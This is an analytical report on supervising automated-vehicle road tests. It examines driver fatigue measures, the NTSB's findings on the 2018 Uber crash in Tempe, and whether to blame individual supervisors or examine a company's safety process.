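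Companies could also make the work less monotonous. Music is cheap and helped somewhat in the simulator. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025) describes a trial of a talking assistant during about 55 minutes of monotonous driving on a road with a 50 km/h limit. Conversation may keep people awake, but the participants were using a system that would prompt them to take over. A test supervisor has to notice failures without a prompt, and a conversation at the wrong moment could be distracting.

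### A second person

The case for a second person rests mainly on experience and reasoning. Templeton claims in *Safety Drivers for Robocars* that pairs should miss fewer failures, but gives no measurements. The benefit depends on whether the two people tend to miss the same failures. Suppose a supervisor misses 1 failure in 50. If the second person catches four out of five of those misses, the pair misses 1 in 250. If the second person is just as bored, or is looking at a laptop, and catches only one in five, the pair misses about 1 in 62.

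Time also limits what a second person can do. They usually have no brake pedal, so they have to speak up, and the supervisor then has to understand and respond. If that takes one extra second, the van travels another 13 metres at 30 mph. A second person is therefore better placed to deal with a supervisor who is nodding off or holding a phone than with a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, because those lapses last long enough for a colleague to notice and stop them before any failure occurs. A company that goes from two people to one, as Uber did before the Tempe crash, needs another way to catch these lapses.

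### Planted test events

A company could also insert artificial events into a shift and record whether the supervisor responds. Airports similarly test their staff by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens. Planted events give supervisors something to find, which may help keep them alert as real failures become rare. They would also let the company measure *p* instead of assuming it.

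Measuring the miss rate takes many events. The early version in the table needed a rate of 1 in 1,000. By the rule of three, supporting a claim that the rate is that low would take about 3,000 events without a miss. Fifty supervisors who each encountered two events per shift would reach that total in 30 shifts.

The events are hard to make realistic without endangering anybody. A dashboard light is safe, but pressing a button when it comes on shows only that the supervisor is awake. The Volvo drivers would probably have passed that test. A fault on a closed track tests whether supervisors make the right decision, but they know they are on a track. On a quiet street, a trainer with a separate cut-off switch could make the van slow unnecessarily or drift slightly within an empty lane. This is closer to the real task, but it adds some risk, and supervisors may get good at recognising only the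 planted faults.

There is a plausible mechanism by which these methods could work, but too little evidence from road testing to show how much they reduce crashes. A company that introduces them could learn more by comparing miss rates before and after.

### Waymo's fatigue programme and published guidance

Waymo has published the most detailed account of how a developer tries to manage supervisor fatigue. *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework*, by Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, divides the work into prevention, monitoring and mitigation. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Explains How It Keeps Test Drivers Attentive & Safe From Fatigue* (2022) suggests that other companies testing autonomous vehicles, including Tesla, could learn from it.

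For the delivery van, prevention might include schedules that allow enough sleep and training in recognising fatigue. Monitoring might combine a cabin camera with check-ins by a person, and mitigation might mean taking a break, changing drivers or ending the shift. Each of these measures has gaps, so it makes sense to combine them. Axios' *Smart cars' biggest safety risk?* (2022) reports Favaro as saying that cameras can help but that technology alone isn't the solution. However, the programme is aimed at fatigue, and a well-rested supervisor can still wrongly expect the ADS to brake.

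Besides SAE International's J3018, two industry documents cover supervisors more broadly. BSI's PAS 1884 is a guide to safety operators in automated vehicle trials. In 2019, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group linked to SAE, published a best practice for selecting, training and overseeing in-vehicle test drivers.

These documents place much of the responsibility on the company, which chooses the supervisors, trains them and decides how to check on them. Outsiders can also compare a programme with the documents. But their recommendations record what experts agree is sensible, and following them doesn't prove that supervisors will catch enough failures. A company could train everyone as recommended and still have a miss rate of 1 in 50 once its ADS fails only every three months, and it would need its own measurements to find out.

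### Independent emergency braking

An emergency braking system that works separately from the ADS doesn't rely on the supervisor noticing anything. If it fails to prevent a fraction *q* of the collisions that would otherwise occur, the collision rate becomes *pq/d*.

Flynn-Evans and colleagues cite studies of human-driven cars in which automatic emergency braking and other crash-avoidance features reduced accident risk by 27% to 56%. If a braking system reduced risk as much for the improved ADS in the table, crash-prone events would fall from one every 500,000 miles to one every 680,000 to 1.1 million miles. A reduction at the upper end of that range would slightly more than offset the decline in supervision.

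This is only a rough guide, because human drivers and automated systems don't fail in the same situations. The benefit also depends on how independent the braking system is from the ADS. If it uses the same camera as the ADS, low sun could disable both. If it has its own radar but the ADS can overrule it, a software error could stop it from braking. Engineers also have to prevent it from braking hard for no reason, which could cause a rear-end collision.

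Emergency braking would do little about the sideways movements in the Avride crashes. Avride responded by restricting lane changes, and its recall also added a collision warning for operators. A warning may give the operator some time, but they still have to understand it and act, whereas restricting lane changes works even if the operator is asleep.

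## The 2018 Tempe crash as a test of both explanations

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber was using to test its ADS hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. The supervisor, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the vehicle, and the ADS had been driving for 19 minutes. One explanation of the crash centres on Vasquez, who was looking down instead of at the road, and another on how Uber ran its test programme. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found strong evidence for both.

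### The last six seconds

The road was dry and lit by street lamps, and the speed limit was 45 mph. Herzberg was walking from the central median towards the right-hand lane, where the car was. The NTSB reconstructed what happened from the car's logs and cabin video:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The supervisor looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the ADS classifies her as a vehicle outside its path |
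| 5.2 | Lidar detects her, and the ADS treats her as a new, unknown object that is standing still |
| 4.2 | The ADS classifies her as a vehicle, at first stationary and then travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | She becomes a bicycle, at first stationary and then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | She becomes an unknown object again, now partly in the car's lane, and the ADS plans to steer around her |
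| 1.2 | She becomes a bicycle directly in the car's path. It is too late to steer around her, and the ADS suppresses braking for one second |
| About 1 | The supervisor looks up |
| 0.2 | The suppression ends, an alarm sounds, and the ADS begins a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The supervisor turns the wheel, with the car travelling at 39 mph |

The supervisor braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

### Why the ADS did not stop

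The ADS detected Herzberg early enough but failed to predict where she was going. It based its predictions partly on an object's previous positions and partly on a goal assigned by object type. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. Unknown objects had no goal, so it treated them as stationary. Each time an object's classification changed, the ADS discarded its tracking history. Herzberg was moving steadily across the road, but the ADS never kept one classification for much more than a second.

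Uber also had not designed the ADS to account for pedestrians who intended to cross outside a crosswalk. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the ADS could still predict such a crossing from a person's movement if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, but it never classified Herzberg as one.

Uber limited how hard the ADS could brake because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. Deceleration could not exceed 7 metres per second squared, or increase by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. If avoiding a collision required more than this, the ADS waited one second, without giving a warning, to check the hazard and give the supervisor a chance to take over. If it still could not avoid the collision within these limits, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, but did not brake hard to reduce the impact.

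The one-second delay probably mattered less than the failure to predict Herzberg's path. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from her and travelling at 43 mph. If the ADS had started braking immediately, within its limits, the force would have built up so slowly that the car would still have hit her at roughly 35 mph. Uber later allowed braking to build up four times as fast. With that change and the same maximum braking force, the car would have hit her at about 23 mph, a much more survivable speed. The ADS needed to recognise the danger earlier to stop in time.

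### The explanation that centres on the supervisor

Vasquez had put her personal phone at the bottom of the centre console before setting off. Records from a video service show that her account was streaming a television show from 9:16 p.m. until 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole trip. She was looking down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds.

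The phone was outside the cabin camera's view, so the evidence that the operator was watching it comes from the streaming records and the direction of her gaze. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction at that time.

The NTSB ruled out fatigue and found no sign that alcohol or drugs had affected the operator. She had completed three weeks of training and had driven this route 73 times with the ADS on. She had no disciplinary record with Uber, which had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. She knew that Uber banned phone use.

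Whether the supervisor could have saved Herzberg by paying attention depends on how much time she had to react. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, about 74 metres from the crash site, as Herzberg was entering the lane beside it. The NTSB estimated that a supervisor who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that moment would have stopped in time. This estimate appears cautious because it matches the 3.9 seconds minus the car's stopping time, a calculation that ignores how much less ground a car covers while braking than at full speed. The car needed about 22 metres to stop from 44 mph, which left 52 metres, or nearly 2.7 seconds, to notice Herzberg and react.

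Herzberg's visibility is harder to judge. Four days after the crash, a police officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a colleague in dark clothing with a bicycle from 194 metres away, but the officer was expecting to see someone. Herzberg appears in the car's video only about two seconds before impact, although NTSB investigators who visited at the same time of night could see considerably more than the video shows.

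In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green argues that very few supervisors would have avoided the collision even if they had been looking at the road. He points to Herzberg's dark clothing, the unlikely place where she was crossing, and the slower reactions of people who monitor automation. He concludes that looking away had no effect on the outcome.

Some drivers in the Volvo experiments hit an obstacle they were looking at, which gives this argument some support. But most avoided it with about three seconds' notice. The comparison is rough, because a pedestrian at night is harder to see than an obstacle on a test track. Still, a supervisor watching the road would have had a much better chance of stopping than one who looked up with a second left.

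### The explanation that centres on Uber's safety process

When Vasquez started training in 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, and the second recorded unusual events on a laptop. That September and October, Uber moved this task to a tablet, gave it to the supervisor and removed the second person, which let it run more cars. A colleague in the passenger seat would have had more than half an hour to notice a television show playing on a phone.

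Uber also switched off the Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its own ADS was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. In many cases, slowing the car without stopping it gave her enough time to walk clear.

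Volvo's result is probably somewhat optimistic. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo designed the system to avoid or soften pedestrian collisions at up to 43 mph, slightly below the test car's speed. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a moving dummy and a bicycle, and the Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Uber later solved the technical conflict by changing its radar frequency and working with Volvo on which braking commands should take priority. It was running both systems together within nine months of the crash.

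Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations was responsible for safety but had no background in safety management. The division also had no formal safety plan, and its only guidance on fatigue was one memo to managers. Its drug-testing policy required a test after the crash, but the division did not test Vasquez then and had never tested her before.

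Managers rarely watched the cabin video. Uber said managers made random spot-checks, but it could not show how often, and it acknowledged that most checks followed a report of a possible violation. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's video before the crash. Regular reviews could have caught phone use and would have shown whether supervisors kept their hands near the wheel as Uber instructed.

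### What Uber could have known beforehand

Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's video checks identified 18 supervisors who had used phones against company rules. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine, although its disciplinary policy called for dismissal when someone used a phone while operating a vehicle. Finding 18 people with so few checks should have suggested that others were doing the same, but Uber could not learn how common the problem was by retraining or dismissing the people it caught.

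The trip also included a warning. On her first loop of the route, about 23 minutes before the crash, Vasquez looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same section of Mill Avenue. At 45 mph, a car covers more than 500 metres in that time. Reviewing the video the next day would have been too late, but a live alert from an attention camera could have led a manager to stop the drive.

Uber used motorised dummies to train its supervisors for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, but it had not properly prepared its software to handle them. Several supervisors told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians while testing. Uber's cars had travelled this route about 50,000 times.

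The place where Herzberg crossed made it easier to anticipate that people would cross outside the crosswalk. The median had a brick area that looked like a footpath, although signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk. In a one-day count after the crash, the city recorded 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists on the stretch, though a nearby concert probably raised the numbers. Records for the previous ten years showed no pedestrian injuries there, so a company that relied only on crash history would have missed the risk.

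Uber's incident records gave less warning of this crash. From September 2016 until the crash, they listed 37 other crashes and incidents with the ADS driving. In 33, another vehicle hit the test car, usually from behind. In two, passers-by vandalised a stationary car. In another, the test car hit a bent post sticking into its lane. In the last, the supervisor took over, swerved away from an oncoming car and hit a parked one. None was a collision with a pedestrian, and the list does not include near misses in which a pedestrian jumped clear or a supervisor braked in time.

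Robbie Miller, an Uber manager who worked in testing operations, had also warned executives directly in an email five days before the crash, according to Efrati's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*. He wrote that the software was dangerous, that some supervisors lacked proper training, and that Uber kept people on after repeated mistakes. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reports that he proposed putting a second person back in each car. Smart Cities Dive adds that he listed incidents Uber had not promptly investigated, including one in which a car drove on the pavement.

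There is good evidence that Miller sent the warning. The Information published the email and checked its claims with current and former employees, according to Fortune (2018). His accident rate is harder to confirm. He described accidents "nearly every other day", but the NTSB counted 37 incidents over 18 months, or about two a month. That count covers only incidents with the ADS driving, so Miller may have included damage during manual driving. Uber may also have failed to record some incidents.

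### The NTSB's probable cause and Green's objection

In November 2019, the NTSB found that the probable cause was "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and the ADS, because she was "visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell ...".

It then listed five contributing factors. The first three concerned Uber, and the NTSB attributed all of them to the company's "inadequate safety culture":

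- "inadequate safety risk assessment procedures"
- "ineffective oversight of vehicle operators"
- a "lack of adequate mechanisms for addressing operators' automation complacency", meaning reduced monitoring by people who supervise a system that usually works
- the impaired pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk
- the Arizona Department of Transportation's "insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing".

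The NTSB called Herzberg impaired because her blood contained a high level of methamphetamine. It said the drug may have affected her judgement or perception, but it could not determine whether she had failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to brake.

The NTSB says it does not assign fault or blame. Green objects that its wording does so anyway, because most readers will conclude that the person named as the probable cause is to blame. He agrees with almost all the NTSB's analysis, which explains that people are bad at monitoring reliable automation and that Uber did too little about it. He therefore finds it astonishing that the NTSB names Uber only as a contributor.

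Green suspects the NTSB follows an old convention in transport safety, in which the probable cause is the event closest to the accident and earlier conditions are contributing factors. But he argues the NTSB applied it inconsistently. Herzberg's crossing was just as close to the collision, yet the NTSB called it a contributing factor. The failure of the ADS was also immediate, but the NTSB listed it as neither a probable cause nor a contributing factor. Green thinks hindsight and a habit of explaining behaviour by personal flaws led investigators to focus on Vasquez. He would assign the main responsibility to Uber and Herzberg, who had more time and opportunity to prevent the collision.

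He has a good point about the wording. The NTSB found that Uber's safety culture created conditions that contributed to Vasquez's distraction, but someone who reads only the probable cause would not learn this. The NTSB could have named her distraction and Uber's lack of safeguards as joint causes on the same evidence.

Green is less convincing when he describes her behaviour as the inevitable result of her circumstances. Starting a television show is different from letting one's mind wander, which anyone would do at times over 73 loops of the same route. The streaming began about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so boredom during that trip can't explain her decision to start it, although boredom on earlier shifts might.

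His explanation also depends on the ADS having been highly reliable. According to Smart Cities Dive, Miller wrote in his email that supervisors had to take over every one to three miles. At that rate, Vasquez would have taken over about four to eleven times on each 11.2-mile loop. This route may have been easier than average, and the NTSB does not say how often she intervened on her earlier loops. But if Miller's figure was roughly right for Tempe, she had regular reminders that the ADS needed help.

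### The legal outcomes

Vasquez is the only person convicted over the crash. The county prosecutor's office had worked with Uber on a campaign against drunk driving, so it passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. In March 2019 the prosecutor there found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable and returned the question of Vasquez's liability to the original office. A grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in 2020.

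In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Shepardson, 2023, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*). According to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, the offence was an undesignated felony, which could become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. Her probation was due to end in July 2026. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter on undisclosed terms ten days after the crash.

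### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all its road testing the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there a week later. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, after internal and external reviews. The changes addressed both the ADS and its supervision:

| At the time of the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|
| One person in the car | Two people, with the one in the driver's seat mainly watching the road |
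| Testing at up to 45 mph | Testing at up to 25 mph |
| Volvo's emergency braking off while the ADS drove | Volvo's emergency braking on |
| One-second suppression of emergency braking | No suppression, and hard braking even if it could only soften an impact |
| Tracking history discarded when the classification changed | Tracking history kept |
| No goal of crossing away from a crosswalk | The ADS could predict such a crossing |
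| Occasional checks of cabin video | A camera that alerted the supervisor and a manager after a glance of several seconds |
| Up to 10 hours' driving | Up to 4 hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after 2 |

Uber also created a safety department, hired people with experience in safety management, and allowed any employee to request a halt to testing over a safety concern. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away and braked in time. This shows that Uber had fixed the fault for this situation, but engineers who know exactly how a crash happened can correct for it without making the software safer in unfamiliar situations.

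Uber made the process changes quickly once it decided to. Most did not depend on new technology, and the company had used two-person crews until a few months before the crash.

### What became of the recommendations

The NTSB issued six recommendations in 2019. It cannot force anyone to carry them out, but it records their formal status in a public database.

Uber was advised to finish setting up a safety management system covering policy, risk management, assurance and promotion. The company expected this to take until 2024, but its own test programme ended when it sold its self-driving division to the developer Aurora in December 2020.

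The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require a safety self-assessment from every company testing an ADS on public roads, and that it evaluate whether each company's safeguards were adequate, including how the company monitored supervisors. Self-assessments were voluntary in 2019, and only 16 companies had submitted one, while California alone had issued 62 permits for testing with a supervisor. NHTSA's later crash-reporting order doesn't meet either recommendation, because it doesn't require a review of safeguards before testing.

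The NTSB also made two recommendations to Arizona. It asked the state to require an application describing how a company would manage crash risk and inattentive supervisors, and to have experts review the application before issuing a permit. When the NTSB reported, 20 months after the crash, Arizona had not changed its requirements, and another company could still have tested there as Uber had.

The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state licensing officials, was to tell other states about the crash and encourage them to adopt the same review. Pennsylvania had already responded to the crash with guidance in July 2018. For testing above 25 mph, it asked for a second person in the front of the car or enhanced training for a supervisor working alone. Applying for Pennsylvania's permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing there applied, and all used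 two-person crews.

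## Whether to examine the safety process or blame the supervisor

After the Tempe crash, a court sentenced the supervisor and Uber rebuilt its test programme. Most lapses lead to neither, because nobody gets hurt. A manager watching cabin video might see a supervisor look away for six seconds on an empty street. The manager could discipline the supervisor, ask what led to the glance, or do both. The argument for examining the safety process runs as follows:

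1. Lapses are a predictable product of the task.
2. Replacing the person who lapsed leaves the conditions behind the lapse in place.
3. Punishment discourages people from reporting lapses, so the company learns less.
4. Each incident should therefore trigger an inquiry into the process.

Someone who accepts all of this can still want a supervisor dismissed. The argument is only that a dismissal doesn't finish the job.

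### Are lapses a product of the task?

A company that has people supervise automated vehicles can expect lapses, even if it can't predict who will lapse or when. Attention fell within minutes in the vigilance studies, and some of the Volvo drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at. In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, his testimony to the US Senate as chairman of the NTSB, Sumwalt (2019) also described drivers as poor at monitoring automation.

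But people can still be to blame for predictable conduct. An insurer can estimate how many people will drive drunk next year, yet each of them will have chosen to. The argument is therefore strong for slips, drowsiness and misplaced trust in the ADS, and weaker for knowing violations such as streaming a television show. Still, a company can expect some supervisors to break a phone ban and plan for it, for example by locking phones away before the vehicle moves.

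### What dismissing a supervisor achieves

Suppose a company has 50 supervisors who each spend three minutes an hour looking away for too long. In each hour that the whole fleet drives, its vehicles go unsupervised for a combined 150 minutes. If the company dismisses one supervisor and hires a typical replacement, the total stays at 150. If one of the 50 instead looks away for 30 minutes an hour, replacing that person cuts the total from 177 minutes to 150, a worthwhile 15% reduction that still leaves most of the problem.

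Dismissing a supervisor may also deter the others. Daniel Nagin's 2013 review of research on crime, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, concludes that the likelihood of getting caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment. Uber's threat to dismiss supervisors for using phones was severe, but the company checked video so rarely that most of them had little reason to fear being caught. A company needs regular checks both to deter lapses and to find out how common they are.

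Penalties can influence only what people choose to do. A penalty can't keep an exhausted person awake, but it might persuade them to sleep more beforehand or to hide how tired they are.

### Punishment and reporting

In 2001 Denmark's parliament passed a law that protected aviation staff from punishment for incidents they reported and kept the reports confidential. Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg, in an account of Danish air traffic control, counted about 15 reports in the year before the new system and 980 in its first year. The law also made it an offence not to report, so the increase can't be credited to the protection alone. The additional reports gave investigators far more information, but they don't prove that flying became safer.

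Evidence from medicine supports the same conclusion. Amy Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) compared medication errors in eight hospital units. She had expected well-led teams to make fewer errors, but their units recorded more. She concluded that nurses with supportive managers were more willing to report and discuss mistakes. The sample was small, and Edmondson compared managers' styles rather than formal policies.

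Besides fear, a lack of feedback can discourage people from reporting. When Evans and colleagues surveyed doctors and nurses in South Australia in 2006, both groups named this barrier most often, and it discouraged about 60% of them. One of the 26 Chinese safety drivers interviewed for *Work with AI and Work for AI* had a similar complaint. He had reported the same fault at the same junction several times, but the company had not fixed it, and he felt that nobody wanted to pay attention to him. Even a company that abolishes every penalty could receive few reports if it never tells people what it did with their reports.

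The interviews also offer slight evidence that supervisors keep quiet about lapses. Few of the 26 interviewees said their attention fell while supervising, and some said it rose, which contradicts most laboratory research. The interviewers suggest this may be because these people drove on busy city streets, usually for no more than an hour at a time. But they also accept that interviewees may have been reluctant to admit neglecting their duties.

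### Just culture

The usual compromise is just culture, a policy that protects people who make or report honest errors but keeps sanctions for reckless or deliberate violations. James Reason described it in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). He rejected a blanket amnesty because workers know that a few colleagues take outrageous risks and would find it unjust to excuse them. He expected those few to commit only a small share of unsafe acts. In a later article he cited aviation maintenance, where reviewers had judged about 90% of quality lapses blameless.

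David Marx, an engineer who trained as a lawyer, developed a version that many hospitals use. He matches the response to the conduct:

- **Human error** calls for consolation. A supervisor scans the street properly but misses a cyclist behind a parked lorry.
- **At-risk behaviour** calls for coaching. A supervisor rests both hands in their lap because everyone on the team does, and no longer thinks of it as a risk.
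- **Reckless behaviour** calls for discipline. A supervisor knows the danger of watching a film and does it anyway.

The outcome does not enter into it, so the film is equally reckless on a shift when the ADS makes no mistake.

Sidney Dekker, a safety scientist and airline pilot, argues in *Just Culture* (2007) that these categories are less objective than they look. Somebody has to decide whether a supervisor was careless or reckless, so he thinks the choice of who decides matters more than the exact boundary between the two. For example, a manager who wrote the shift schedule is a poor judge of whether a tired supervisor was reckless.

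### Applying the substitution test

Reason recommends a test devised by Neil Johnston, an airline pilot and human-factors researcher. The test is whether a colleague with the same training and experience would have done the same thing in the same circumstances, knowing what the person knew at the time. If the answer is probably yes, blaming the individual will do little good.

If a supervisor dozes off in the tenth hour of a shift, the inquiry should start with the schedule. People in the NASA-led study grew sleepy in less than an hour of supervising, so a comparable colleague could easily have dozed off too. If it then turns out that the supervisor had worked all day at another job and told nobody, the company should ask whether a colleague would have started the shift. If withdrawing meant losing a night's pay, many colleagues might also have kept quiet, and the pay rule is part of the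 explanation.

A supervisor who watches a film on shift fails the test, assuming most colleagues would not do the same, so discipline is fair. The company still has to find out how many shifts the supervisor spent this way, why nobody noticed, and whether others are doing it.

The test is flawed because it measures what people normally do, not what is safe. If half the team watches films while supervising, a supervisor who does the same passes, although the danger to pedestrians is unchanged. Such a pass shows that managers have allowed the behaviour to become normal, and does not excuse it. Colleagues may also misjudge what they would have done, especially if they know that somebody died. A company can reduce this problem by describing the situation to them without the outcome and checking their answers against randomly chosen cabin video.

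A "no blame" policy can let managers avoid responsibility if it treats their decisions as anonymous system factors. The remedy is to apply the same test to them, asking whether a competent manager with the same information would have removed the second person from each test car without adding another check on the supervisor. A manager who knew nothing about automation complacency made a different kind of error from one who had read a warning about it the week before.

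Just culture is also limited to what the company owes its staff. An injured person, or the family of someone who has died, may want an explanation, an apology, compensation and proof of change. Dekker recommends asking who was hurt, what they need and who is obliged to provide it. That obligation often falls on the company, because a supervisor can't redesign the software or publish the records. A supervisor who was reckless may still be prosecuted, but a conviction may leave most of the family's questions unanswered.

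### The moral crumple zone

Blame often falls on the person nearest the controls. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of an impact. When a complex automated system fails, an operator with limited control over it may bear most of the moral and legal responsibility. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense.

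Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency cooling pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system, and headlines attributed the accident to human error. But no instrument showed them the level of cooling water directly. They had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. The plant's managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the filter whose blockage started the accident.

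Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Two of its three pilots had little experience of flying without heavy automation. Under the certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover itself goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed. A test programme has the same problem if it counts every unhandled autonomy failure as a supervisor lapse without asking whether anyone could have responded in time. Avride avoided this in its recall filing by acknowledging that its software had left operators too little time.

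Within days of the Tempe crash, attention turned to the safety driver. The city's police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. The NTSB published its first account of the software's failures two months later.

Operators are not always blamed. In the mid-1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and people blamed the software. Elish suggests this was because the technicians had no way to see that the machine had malfunctioned, and because investigators had already spent months on the causes by the time the press took an interest. People are therefore most likely to blame an operator soon after a well-publicised accident, when they can see what the operator did but not yet what the software did.

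Elish's concept describes blame that falls on someone with limited control. It is more useful as a warning than as a way to decide a case, because a reviewer still has to establish how much control the person had. Vasquez, for example, could have watched the road, even though she could not have corrected the ADS's classification of Herzberg.

### How safety drivers experience responsibility

The Chinese interviews were conducted between March and July 2022 with 26 current and former staff of eight companies. Eight of the 26 said they would face punishment or even dismissal over accidents, and two-thirds thought their company assigned responsibility unfairly.

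Chinese traffic law did not hold the ADS responsible at the time, so the safety driver was also liable for offences that the ADS alone had caused. One man said his company paid some compensation when this happened but could not restore the points on his licence. A driver with a bad record may struggle to find other driving work, and most of the 26 had few alternatives.

Companies had different rules about who was responsible for an accident. One interviewee described a zero-tolerance policy under which any accident was the safety driver's responsibility. At another company, experienced drivers answered for accidents caused by the new drivers they had trained. A third company reduced a driver's responsibility if the ADS was driving, but not if the driver had been asleep, distracted or on the phone.

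Another man said the company could blame him for helping to cause a crash if he took over just before it, or for failing in his duty if he didn't. Such a rule is unfair, and it is useless as a deterrent because an attentive driver can't avoid punishment by behaving well. The policy that singles out sleep and phone use gives drivers a reason to avoid things they can control.

Several interviewees said they would take over even if it was too late to help and doing nothing might clear them of blame. This is reassuring about their motives, but they said it in an interview, and one admitted he didn't know what his colleagues would do.

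### TuSimple and the five whys

On 6 April 2022, the developer TuSimple was testing a self-driving truck on a motorway in Tucson, Arizona, when it veered left and hit a concrete barrier. A safety driver and an engineer were on board, and nobody was injured. KGUN 9's *TuSimple reports April crash to NHTSA* describes a filing in which the company blamed the two people in the cab, not the technology, because they had engaged the automated driving system without completing its set-up. The safety driver regained control after the truck touched the barrier.

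According to an internal company report that the Wall Street Journal's *Self-Driving Truck Accident Draws Attention to Safety at TuSimple* (2022) drew on, nobody had rebooted the ADS properly, so when it came on, it carried out a left-turn command that was two and a half minutes old. A truck at 65 mph covers about 2.7 miles in that time. The software should have erased the command but hadn't.

A common way to investigate such an event is the "five whys", which Toyota made popular. The investigator asks why the event happened, then why that cause arose, and continues until the answer is something the company can fix. Here the method gives two different results:

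| Question | Following the crew | Following the software |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the truck hit the barrier? | It turned sharply left | It turned sharply left |
| Why did it turn? | The ADS carried out an old command | The ADS carried out an old command |
| Why did it do that? | The crew had not rebooted it properly | Nothing had erased the command or checked its age |
| Why was that? | They skipped part of the procedure | The design relied on a perfect reboot |
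| What should change? | Retrain the crew | Reject old commands, and block engagement until the ADS is ready |

Every answer in the table is consistent with the internal report. The method's weakness is that it follows only one path, which the investigator chooses. Alan Card criticized its use in healthcare for this reason in *The Problem with '5 Whys'* (2017). An investigator who works for the company may be tempted to choose the path that ends with the crew.

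Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University told the Journal that blaming the whole crash on human error was misleading. They listed three common safeguards that would have prevented the crash: the truck should not let anyone engage an ADS that isn't working properly, should ignore commands even a few hundredths of a second old, and should never turn so sharply at 65 mph.

TuSimple's own response supports examining the safety process. According to Transport Topics' *TuSimple Cleared by FMCSA Over 2022 Arizona Incident*, the company added automated checks "to prevent this kind of human error from ever happening again". If an automated check could have prevented the crash, its absence was one of the causes. The company also said that the federal truck safety regulator had imposed no penalties, but the lack of penalties doesn't establish what caused the crash.

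The company may have missed earlier warnings. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that safety drivers had reported another fault, in which turning the steering wheel didn't always switch the ADS off, and that managers had dismissed their concerns. TuSimple replied that it asks employees to raise risks and reviews what they say.

### Methods that look beyond one chain of causes

Three established methods make it harder for investigators to blame only the supervisor in the vehicle. AcciMap, devised by Jens Rasmussen, is a diagram of decisions and events at every level from the equipment up to government, with arrows showing how each influenced the others. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) sorts failures into ready-made categories at four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions behind them, supervision by managers, and the organisation. STAMP-CAST, developed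 by Nancy Leveson, treats safety as a control problem. Investigators draw the hierarchy of people and organisations that should have kept the activity safe, then look for missing controls and for information that never reached the people who needed it.

In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues applied these and five other methods to the Tempe crash to find the best one for a proposed British body that would investigate road collisions.

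| Method | What Stanton and colleagues found with it | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | 19 people, organisations and other actors, and 39 decisions, actions and events | It has no standard categories, so two analysts may produce different maps |
| HFACS | Phone use as a routine violation, alongside too many tasks for one driver and no plan to detect risky behaviour | The original version stops at the company and leaves out regulators |
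| STAMP-CAST | Failures at every level, mostly in control and less in feedback | It takes time and expertise, and complex human and organisational factors are hard to place |

The researchers recommended AcciMap, which scored best overall on their theoretical, methodological and practical criteria. The map led to 21 possible recommendations, from international standards for road testing to putting phones in the glovebox before the vehicle moves. However, the ratings were the researchers' own judgements, and for most of the methods they found little evidence that different analysts would reach the same result.

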